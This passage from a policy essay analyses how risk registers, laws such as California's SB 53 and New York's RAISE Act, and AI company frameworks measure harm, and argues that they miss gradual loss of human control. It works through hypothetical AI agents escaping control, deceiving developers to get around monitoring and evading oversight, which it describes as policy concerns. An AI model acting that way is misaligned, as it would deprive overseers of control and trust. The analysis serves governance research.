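Some climate scientists would rather change what the metric counts than choose between 20 and 100 years. Lynch, Cain and colleagues describe GWP*, a method that converts methane emissions into carbon dioxide equivalents mainly according to changes in the rate of methane emissions. It does this because the two gases accumulate differently. If a herd of cattle emits 100 tonnes of methane a year, its methane in the air levels off at about 1,180 tonnes, because old methane then breaks down as fast as new methane arrives. By contrast, a power station that emits carbon dioxide at a steady rate keeps adding to the amount in the air.

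*Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, a presentation by IPCC scientists Collins and Frame (2021), compares two ways of counting a new source that emits one tonne of methane a year. Under the ordinary 100-year metric, it counts as 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide every year. Under GWP*, it counts as 108 tonnes a year for the first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. Both methods reach 2,700 tonnes after a century, but GWP* puts most of that total in the first two decades, when the amount of methane in the air is growing.

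The timing matters for policy. Collins and Frame compare a permanent cut of 50 million tonnes of methane a year with its equivalent under the 100-year metric, a cut of 1,350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. After a century the two cuts have similar effects on temperature, but the methane cut lowers peak warming more. The 100-year metric also fails to track methane's shrinking contribution to warming when emissions fall, while GWP* tracks it fairly well.

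However, GWP* brings back the problem of the baseline. If a country cuts its methane emissions from 100 million tonnes a year to 90 million, the formula in the presentation counts its remaining emissions as minus 405 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for the next 20 years. A poorer country that goes from zero to 10 million tonnes is counted as emitting 1,080 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, although it emits a ninth as much methane. The figures describe reasonably well how each change affects warming, but they are a poor guide to who should pay for it. Collins and Frame acknowledge such complaints about fairness and treat them as a matter of how people use the metric.

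The IPCC's 2021 report recommends no single metric, because the right one depends on the goal. Collins and Frame suggest that countries report long-lived and short-lived gases separately, which would let readers see what a combined figure hides.

### What carries over to AI

Yearly revaluation would help with some slow losses of human control. In the earlier example of the payments office, a count of missed payments didn't show that trained staff were leaving. Even without a longer window, an annual forecast of staff numbers would show after the first year that the office was on course to have too few by year seven.

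Harms, like methane and other greenhouse gases, also differ in how long they last. If a chatbot gives a traveller the wrong train time, most of the damage ends within a day. If a government closes the college that trains its tax inspectors, the damage may grow for decades as the old inspectors retire. A single long-window score could make a burst of short-lived harms look minor beside the closure, and a one-year score could do the reverse. Separate totals for short-lived and long-lasting harms would avoid this, as they would for the gases.

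The comparison with AI is weakest on data. Richards and colleagues had 46 years of deaths, sorted by age and sex, and their models still put the chance of one payout for men anywhere from 18% to 84%. Nobody has a comparable record of human control over institutions, and AI systems change much faster than death rates do. Actuaries also have an agreed unit of loss, since they can express extra years of life in pounds or euros. Climate scientists agree on how to measure heating, even though they disagree about how long the window should be. But there is no accepted way to add a loss of human control over courts to a loss of control over power grids.

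Capital also protects an insurer in a way that it can't protect a government. An insurer with enough money can keep paying pensions however long its customers live. A tax authority that no longer employs anyone who understands its software could need years to train replacements, even with plenty of money in reserve.

Yearly revaluation works only if new evidence can move the forecast in either direction. Actuaries' models allow this, since death rates sometimes rise. With Sahoo's model, officials who updated the starting figure every January might change the date of the collapse but would never get a forecast of recovery.

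## The UK National Risk Register and its two-year and five-year windows

The British government looks two or five years ahead when it assesses emergencies that could strike the whole country, compared with the one year that Solvency II requires of insurers. It keeps its full findings in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes most of them in a National Risk Register for emergency planners and businesses. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 95 risks (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026), including a pandemic, a national power cut and terrorist attacks.

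### How officials score a risk

Officials begin with a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of a risk they consider plausible, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Officials then score the harm on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and combine these scores into one impact score from 1 to 5. In *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, Owen (2023) describes a score of 5, or catastrophic, as more than a thousand deaths and a cost of tens of billions of pounds.

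The likelihood score also runs from 1 to 5. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period. That period is two years for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, because those threats can change quickly, and five years for everything else. Both periods are forecast horizons that limit when an emergency can happen, but the impact score also accounts for how long the harm lasts.

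A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. The table applies these bands to two invented hazards. The steady one has a 0.3% chance each year. The growing one has a 0.1% chance in the first year, 0.2% in the second, 0.3% in the third and so on. The yearly chances combine into a cumulative probability, as with the flooded house.

| Years ahead | Steady hazard | Score | Growing hazard | Score |
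|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 2 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 25 | 7% | 4 | 28% | 5 |

The steady hazard falls into three different bands although the hazard itself does not change. The Cabinet Office puts malicious and non-malicious risks on the same scale so that people can compare them directly. But if a cyber attack on data centres and an accidental failure of those data centres each had a 0.3% yearly chance, the attack would score 2 over its two-year window and the failure would score 3 over its five-year window.

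A longer horizon helps distinguish growing hazards from steady ones. The growing hazard and the steady one look equally likely over five years, but over 25 years the growing one is about four times as likely. If every hazard were steady, a longer horizon would raise the probabilities without changing their order.

### The change from two years to five

In 2021 the classified assessment used a two-year horizon for every risk. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that this failed to account properly for risks that emerge slowly or are unlikely in the short term. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, defended the two-year period, arguing that officials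 can give a more nuanced account of a risk over two years because its direction becomes less certain further ahead.

In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the inquiry. The next full classified assessment, finished in autumn 2022, extended the horizon for non-malicious risks to five years, and the 2023 register did the same. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says officials can assess those risks with confidence over the longer period. In a January 2023 debate, Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the inquiry, asked for an assurance that the government would look beyond five years. According to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years" and offered to discuss the point later.

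Lengthening the window from two years to five made less difference than the argument over it might suggest. A rare hazard with a constant annual probability is about 2.5 times as likely to occur in the longer window. Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it, so such a hazard could move up by one band at most. The Lords inquiry found that many of the likelihood estimates are themselves uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

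A longer window also doesn't make up for a badly chosen scenario. The 2017 register assessed disease risks over five years and gave new infectious diseases a likelihood score of 4 out of 5, but its scenario for them involved no more than 100 deaths. Covid-19 reached Britain well within the five years and had killed more than 166,000 people there by November 2021. The register's scenario for pandemic flu, with up to 750,000 deaths, was a far better guide to the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic.

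### Why chronic risks left the register

Officials also removed chronic risks from the 2023 edition, a change that matters more for slow harm. The Cabinet Office describes these risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. They included climate change, organised crime, antimicrobial resistance and AI. The register now covers only acute risks, meaning discrete events that may need an emergency response.

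That definition works as an event window, although it has no stated length. Officials could extend the forecast horizon to a hundred years and still leave out a gradual loss of human control, because the emergency might have no start date.

The rule applies however large the harm is. According to the Cabinet Office, antimicrobial resistance kills an estimated 7,600 people a year in the UK, or 38,000 over a five-year window if the rate holds. Organised crime costs the country at least £37 billion a year. These annual figures exceed the register's catastrophic levels for deaths and cost respectively, but neither risk appears on the chart.

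There is still a good case for separating chronic risks from acute ones. A fire service can rehearse its response to a flood and store pumps, but it can't do much about thirty years of careless prescribing. The Cabinet Office argues that chronic risks mostly call for changes in policy and strategy. It also builds general capabilities for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or loss of power, and planning these requires events with a recognisable scale and duration.

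Probability scores would tell planners little about chronic risks. Climate change is already happening, so the chance that it happens within five years is 100%. It would get the same likelihood score as the assassination of a public figure in the 2023 edition, because the register's top score covers every likelihood above 25%.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, broadly welcomed the new register. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) supports the five-year horizon, but warns that removing chronic risks makes it more important to assess them thoroughly elsewhere. It recommends looking 15 to 25 years ahead. CLTR also objected that the acute risks left out AI, which could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. This criticism is fair, because the government put AI in only one category even though the Cabinet Office wrote that advances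 in AI have both chronic and acute implications.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The replacement appeared almost two years later. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) page, dated 8 July 2025, describes it as the government's first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks. The assessment identifies 26 such risks under seven themes, from biosecurity to the economy. Twenty-five have their own chapters, and the analysis of the other, end-to-end encryption, was still under review.

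The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* doesn't give the risks probability scores, on the grounds that such methods work less well for systemic and enduring problems. The analysis began with a literature review, and experts inside and outside government challenged the findings. It then drew on existing government scenarios, workshops about possible futures and a map of how chronic and acute risks might affect one another.

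The chapters divide the future into "short-term" trajectories and "longer-term" uncertainties without saying when one ends and the other begins. Specific periods appear in a workshop exercise for organisations that want to use the document, which asks them to imagine a scenario's consequences after 2–3, 3–5 and 5–20 years. This comes close to the period CLTR wanted, but readers have to make the long-range assessment themselves.

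The AI chapter covers biased decisions, privacy, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, job losses and a possible arms race between countries. It doesn't discuss people losing control of AI systems or of the institutions that come to depend on them. It warns that automation could reduce income tax receipts, but not that this could weaken citizens' influence over the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. It also suggests that AI could open up some jobs by reducing the skill they require, but doesn't discuss who could do the work if the AI failed.

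A neighbouring chapter, on the dominance of global technology companies, comes closer. It considers firms that threaten to leave a country unless its government cuts taxes and regulation, which could weaken the government's control. This shift of power to companies is only part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Linking slow risks to emergencies

The UK Government's 2026 guide lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. It also says that whenever officials update the register or the classified assessment, the owner of each risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. This duty could indirectly bring slow harm back into the register.

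The payments office from the first section shows how this might work. It loses 10 of its original 100 trained people a year and needs 40 if its AI fails. An official who assesses an AI outage today and looks five years ahead would expect 50 trained people, which is enough. An official repeating the assessment in year two would look ahead to year seven and find only 30. With a two-year horizon, the same warning would not come until year five.

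If a decline is predictable, a horizon that moves forward with every update gives about as many years of warning as its own length. Five years is plenty if the office can train replacements in two years, but too short if training takes ten. Officials would do better to base the horizon on how long repair would take.

However, the duty covers a chronic risk only where that risk worsens an acute event. If AI gradually took over the drafting of laws and nothing ever broke down, a risk owner would have no emergency to connect it to.

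Recent government work on loss of control concentrates on its sudden form. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from October, describes the risk as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Officials are studying how to identify and report near misses, and how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. This work is useful for incidents that unfold over hours or days. Near-miss reports would do little to reveal the payments office's loss of trained staff, because that loss causes no errors at first.

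### Scores, owners and budgets

Chronic risks have no scores comparable to those in the register, and it is hard to tell from an undated account of possible futures whether AI deserves more attention than, say, plant pests. Officials could score chronic risks on something other than probability. The risk researcher Ortwin Renn described one such system to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee. Its nine indicators include how long damage lasts, whether it can be reversed and how long it takes to appear after its cause. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of this system.

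Renn sorts risks into classes named after figures from Greek myth. Climate change belongs to "Cassandra", where experts understand the danger fairly well but society neglects it because the damage comes late. Gradual disempowerment seems closer to "Pandora's box", the class for lasting, widespread and irreversible damage whose likelihood and scale are both uncertain. A minister still wouldn't know how likely the loss is, but the classification would record whether it can be reversed, which a score for impact and likelihood does not.

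Ownership is uneven for both acute and chronic risks. A department or other public body owns each acute risk and must assess it, but CLTR complained that the 2023 register didn't assign responsibility for individual risks or set deadlines for reducing them. Some chronic risks have strong arrangements of their own, such as the Climate Change Act, which gives climate adaptation a legal basis, and the five-year national action plan for antimicrobial resistance.

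Several bodies work on AI, but there is no equally clear arrangement for gradual loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the existing edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. Jarvis also pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. However, the AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis names no department as the owner of the risk and sets no budget for reducing it. The analysis also includes a caution that the mitigations it lists may not represent current policy.

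A place in the register doesn't guarantee money or action. Pandemic flu had been in the government's highest priority tier since 2010, and a large exercise in 2016 found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The Lords inquiry concluded that the government had not acted on the exercise's central lessons before Covid-19 arrived. Giving AI a score of 5 might therefore achieve less than giving a named official the money and authority to preserve human skills.

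Regular scrutiny would also help. The government plans to publish its next analysis of chronic risks before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called for a cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. That statement could cover chronic risks as well as emergencies if it compared the country with a fixed starting year, not just with the year before.

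## California's single-incident rule and OpenAI's test of immediate harm

The British register leaves out slow harm because slow harm has no start date to plan around. California's main law on advanced AI has a similar gap, since it counts harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the state.

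### Ten incidents that don't add up

Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the law's definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

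- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose AI agents escape their users' control ten times a year, and each time they kill 40 people and seriously injure nobody else. They kill 4,000 people in a decade, but no incident passes the threshold. A single escape that killed 51 people would pass it. The law counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 11 seriously injured survivors would put any of these incidents over the threshold. The example therefore has to assume that nobody else is seriously injured, which is unlikely.

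The law is also broader than the example suggests, because it covers foreseeable risks as well as harm that has already happened. If the deaths per incident varied randomly around an average of 40, each incident would have about a 5% chance of killing more than 50 people. With ten incidents a year, the chance of at least one that large would be about 42%, which a developer could reasonably be expected to foresee. The single-incident rule works worst when harm is spread across many small incidents. With 40 incidents a year averaging 10 deaths each, the yearly total would still be 400, but the chance of any incident killing more than 50 people would be practically zero.

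The law requires a running total for computing power but not for deaths. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers must include any later fine-tuning in that total. A model initially trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10^25 is therefore covered.

Legislators could make the law cover the ten escapes by counting all deaths and serious injuries from the listed conduct over any twelve-month period. The total would then reach 80 with the second escape. This would add little routine harm to the count, since AI-assisted weapons and runaway agents shouldn't hurt dozens of people in an ordinary year. A yearly total that wasn't limited to the listed conduct would be much harder to defend, because a product with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 50 serious injuries in a year without being unusually dangerous.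 Nearly every large developer would then always have a catastrophic risk under the law.

The payments office from the first section, which loses its trained staff, would still fall outside the definition because its AI hasn't killed anyone or destroyed property and remains under its owner's control. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a federal agency could lawfully hand all its decisions to AI without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

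### What developers must report

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", a category that covers more than the definition of catastrophic risk does. One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers would therefore have to report all ten escapes.

Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement covers only deception that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the single-incident rule applies to catastrophic risk, deception that raised the risk of many small harms, but not of one large one, wouldn't qualify.

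*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the deadlines. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary.

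The ten escapes should appear in that summary, but legislators might struggle to interpret them. The summary is anonymised, so ten escapes by one company's model could look the same as one escape by each of ten companies' models. It also covers only one year at a time, although anyone can add the yearly figures together.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have given the state more early warnings. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Missing a few reports of near misses may not matter much for a sudden accident if the state learns about the accident itself within 15 days, but the early signs of a slow decline may be the only thing to report while it is still easy to act.

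The largest developers must also send the state a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of AI every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Officials could compare these summaries over several years and look for a trend, which they can't do with reports that arrive only after something goes wrong. However, the summaries use the same single-incident definition of catastrophic risk. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only to those that determine which models and developers the law applies to.

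The definition leaves out slower harm deliberately. The committee's analysis describes "systemic risks" from widespread reliance on AI, including lost jobs, concentrated markets and failures that spread because many organisations use the same model. It calls the potential implications for democracy and human rights "profound". But its explanation of the definition follows the advice of a working group appointed by Newsom, which told policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the risk AI adds to what earlier technologies already posed.

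### New York and the European Union

New York started with a different definition but later adopted almost the same one as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original Act applied to "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the rewrite lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and required the harm to come from a single incident. The amending bill's text, published by the New York State Senate, matches the wording of California's law on both points.

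These changes have opposite effects. An accident that kills 60 people now counts, though it fell short of the original threshold. Ten escapes that kill 40 people each arguably counted under the original wording, because they kill 400 in total, but now they clearly don't. Anyone who looked only at the number of victims would think New York had made the definition stricter.

New York requires faster reporting. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers have 72 hours, and that the duty begins once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In California, the duty begins only once an incident has definitely occurred. New York's rule should produce more early reports of possible incidents. But its list of reportable incidents seems to have shrunk. The National Law Review describes an earlier version that included critical failures of technical or administrative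 controls. Reporting these could have revealed some oversight failures before anyone was hurt.

The European Union (EU) comes closer to covering slow harm. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter lists rapid onset as one sign of a "systemic" risk, since harm that arrives quickly may outpace attempts to limit it. Speed isn't essential, though, and the same list includes harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse and harm that sets off other risks. A slow loss could qualify on both of those grounds if it also met the Code's essential conditions, such as a link to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

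In practice, the Code puts most weight on four named risks: cyberattacks, weapons that could kill on a large scale, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that description, the payments office still has control in year eight because it can shut down its AI at any time, but it no longer has enough trained people to make the payments afterwards.

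### OpenAI's five criteria

AI companies also have their own policies for deciding which risks deserve the most attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing new models for a few dangerous capabilities and preparing safeguards before it releases them. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To join this list, a capability must create a risk that meets all five criteria in the table. The last column applies them to a world in which many governments replace trained staff with AI until they can't function without it.

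| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Slow loss of trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably met |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Probably not met |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Depends on what follows |
| Net new | Harm that existing tools, such as those available in 2021, couldn't cause in the same way or on the same scale | Probably met |
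| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy | Met if governments can't rebuild |

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher than California's threshold for catastrophic harm, but OpenAI doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. A runaway agent that kills 60 people in one incident meets California's definition but falls well below OpenAI's threshold. If agents escaped ten times a year and killed 40 people each time, no escape would meet California's definition, but the 2,000 deaths over five years would be enough to meet OpenAI's.

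OpenAI's test of immediate harm is in its fifth criterion, which requires a risk to be "instantaneous" or "irremediable". The first condition alone would exclude almost any gradual process, but a risk can qualify under the second, which has no time limit. OpenAI describes an irremediable outcome as one whose severe harms are inevitable once it occurs, because people have no feasible way to remedy it. This is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return.

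By year seven, the payments office has too few trained people. This loss is remediable if a college can train replacements in two years, but it might be irremediable if the college has closed and nobody who understands the old system is still working. OpenAI doesn't say how long or expensive a remedy can be before it stops being feasible, although for slow harm this matters as much as the size of the loss.

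OpenAI has used the second half of the criterion to justify tracking a process that takes months. It describes AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI research could exceed people's ability to oversee it. One test for the highest level of concern is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

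This test has a fixed baseline and a window longer than one incident, but it can miss large amounts of progress spread over many years. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would meet the test after two and a half years' worth of progress, while ten years at four times the 2024 pace would produce forty years' worth without meeting it. OpenAI's alternative test, an AI research scientist that outperforms people, might catch the slower case.

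The second criterion is a bigger obstacle to tracking a gradual loss of human control. Suppose two payments offices use the same AI model. One keeps 100 trained people and has them do the work by hand for a week each year, while the other dismisses all its staff. The model gets the same score on every capability test, but only the first office could still work without it. Since the danger depends mostly on what the offices do, no test of the model alone could track it closely.

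The severity criterion may be an obstacle too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people get richer while losing influence. That outcome might be terrible without causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it could fall outside a definition that counts only those harms.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI also tracked persuasion, the ability of AI to change what people believe or do, until it moved this risk out of its framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The framework's reasons for the change are that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks don't meet the criteria for inclusion.

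OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails, so we shouldn't assume that the company removed it because its harms develop too slowly. The passage refers to the definition of severe harm, and persuasion's harms could also be difficult to measure. An experiment can show whether a chatbot changes someone's mind, but it would be much harder to show how many such changes would ruin an election.

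The first reason is partly right. One company can't repair public debate on its own, particularly if its competitors offer similar chatbots. But the replacement measures suit deliberate campaigns better than gradual change. Investigators can find and ban a group that uses fake accounts to influence an election, but they have nobody to ban if public opinion shifts over twenty years because people ask the same few AI systems for everyday advice.

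### A fixed baseline and a moving one

OpenAI's "net new" criterion compares AI with the tools people had without it, for example in 2021. In the biological weapons test, which also uses 2021, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to that year's tools would provide. Using a fixed year prevents the baseline from shifting with each new model.

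The framework also allows the baseline to change. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI doesn't specify a starting date for judging that increase, so a series of small adjustments could each pass and still add up to a large increase, like the yearly falls in the opening example. The requirement to stay safer than the competitor wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because OpenAI could meet it while both companies' standards kept falling.

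The clause makes sense because OpenAI's safeguards protect people less once anyone can get the same dangerous help from a competitor, yet they still make its models less useful to honest researchers. It would still help if OpenAI reported how much risk all such adjustments had added since 2021, alongside the effect of the latest one. OpenAI could then lower a safeguard that no longer worked, but it couldn't make a long series of concessions look minor by reporting each one separately.

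California's working group left its baseline even looser. It asked whether AI creates risks beyond the levels "society is accustomed to" from earlier technologies, such as search engines. People become accustomed to new risks, so this baseline could shift without anyone deciding to change it. The law is firmer about information that people can already find elsewhere. It excludes risks from that information only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI that includes chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous output because a competitor's chatbot provides it too.

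### Assessing one model at a time

OpenAI usually assesses a model, or an important change to one, before deployment. These assessments can catch slow progress because the thresholds are levels of capability and don't reset with each release. If ten models each improve a little, the tenth can still reach the "High" level. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. The weak point is deciding when to test, because smaller updates come under the framework only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability or have a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover.

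Assessing each model separately also misses growth in how much people depend on a model. Suppose 100 government offices use a model when OpenAI releases it, and 10,000 use it three years later. If its capabilities stayed the same, new capability tests would show no change.

Other developers have triggered tests based on accumulated change. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to fully assessing a model once it had at least four times the effective computing power of the last fully assessed model, or once six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

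Anthropic's rule keeps the same baseline until the next full assessment. If three models in a row each have 60% more computing power than the one before, the third has 4.1 times the baseline amount and triggers an assessment, even though no single step comes close to a fourfold increase. In February 2026, Anthropic also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months on the models it has in use, which could reveal changes between releases. But both companies' triggers depend on what models can do, so they share OpenAI's difficulty accounting for institutions' growing reliance on a model whose abilities haven't changed.

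OpenAI now has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It includes California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also restores manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, to the list of risks, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no severity levels. The company argues that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand. That seems right for slow effects, as long as the monitoring covers more than organised campaigns.

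The same framework has three levels for loss of control. At the lowest, a model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At the highest, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. These levels describe how hard it would be to stop a model that resisted. The payments office could become dependent on a model at the lowest level, because the model only has to be good enough for managers to stop training people.

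The framework requires OpenAI, when it approves a model, to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and to list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this reasoning. OpenAI could include dependence on the model, such as a public service becoming unable to operate without it. A slow change outside the company could then reopen a decision OpenAI made years earlier.

OpenAI's latest safety work has moved towards shorter measurement windows. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. This makes each training run the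 unit of assessment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides safeguards between research, use inside the company and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company trains models without internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are a good defence against a model that tries to escape during training, when an hour's delay could be disastrous. They offer much less protection once an institution such as the payments office can't work without the model.

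### Why lawmakers and companies prefer discrete harms

A single incident gives a regulator something to investigate. It has a date, which starts the 15-day clock, and usually a record of what the model did. Investigators can examine whether the model materially contributed to the deaths. If a tax authority loses its skills over twenty years, the cause might be the developer that sold the software, the ministers who cut the training budget or the managers who stopped hiring. It would be hard to prove how much each contributed, and unfair to fine the developer for the whole loss.

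Companies also have more power over capabilities than over institutions. OpenAI can delay a model that helps people make weapons, train it to refuse, or restrict who can use it, but it can't make a government keep its staff. A policy that listed every social problem connected with AI might also distract employees from the few risks they can reduce directly. OpenAI similarly defends its high threshold for severe harm by saying that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

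Supporters of SB 53 also see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a supportive report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and the report urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. But legislators will mostly learn about incidents from these reports, so after ten years California could have an excellent record of AI accidents and still not know which skills its own agencies had lost.

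The need for proof doesn't justify requiring a single incident, either. The Assembly committee supports the law's transparency rules with the example of tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. A product that killed millions of people gradually, as smoking does, would pose no catastrophic risk under a single-incident definition. Yet researchers established the link between smoking and lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers over many years, without having to trace any death to a particular cigarette. This kind of proof is slow, however, and if a government waited for it, its agencies might no longer be able to manage without AI.

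Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem of assigning blame by placing a separate reporting duty on organisations that use AI. A developer rarely knows how many people at a payments office could still do the work by hand, but the office can count them. It could report that number every year, and nobody would have to prove that the AI or its developer had caused harm.

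## AI harm counted per incident and per conversation

AI developers in California report incidents to the state rather than to the public, so researchers who count AI harms mostly rely on databases built from news stories. These databases count harm per incident. AI companies can also count it per conversation because they hold the transcripts. A harm that builds up across many incidents or conversations can look minor in both counts.

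### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Three well-known public databases each use their own definition: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

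| Database | What counts as an incident | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part | Submissions that editors review |
| AIAAIC | A "sudden" event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Submissions that editors review |
| OECD monitor | An "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm | News stories that AI models sort |

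Suppose newspapers run a story every month about the benefits agency from the first section, whose software wrongly refuses 400 claims a year. The AIAAIC repository might not list it as an incident, because nothing sudden happened. The AIID's editors could list it once. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) accepts a "traceable series of occurrences" as well as a single event, and would date the entry to the first documented refusal.

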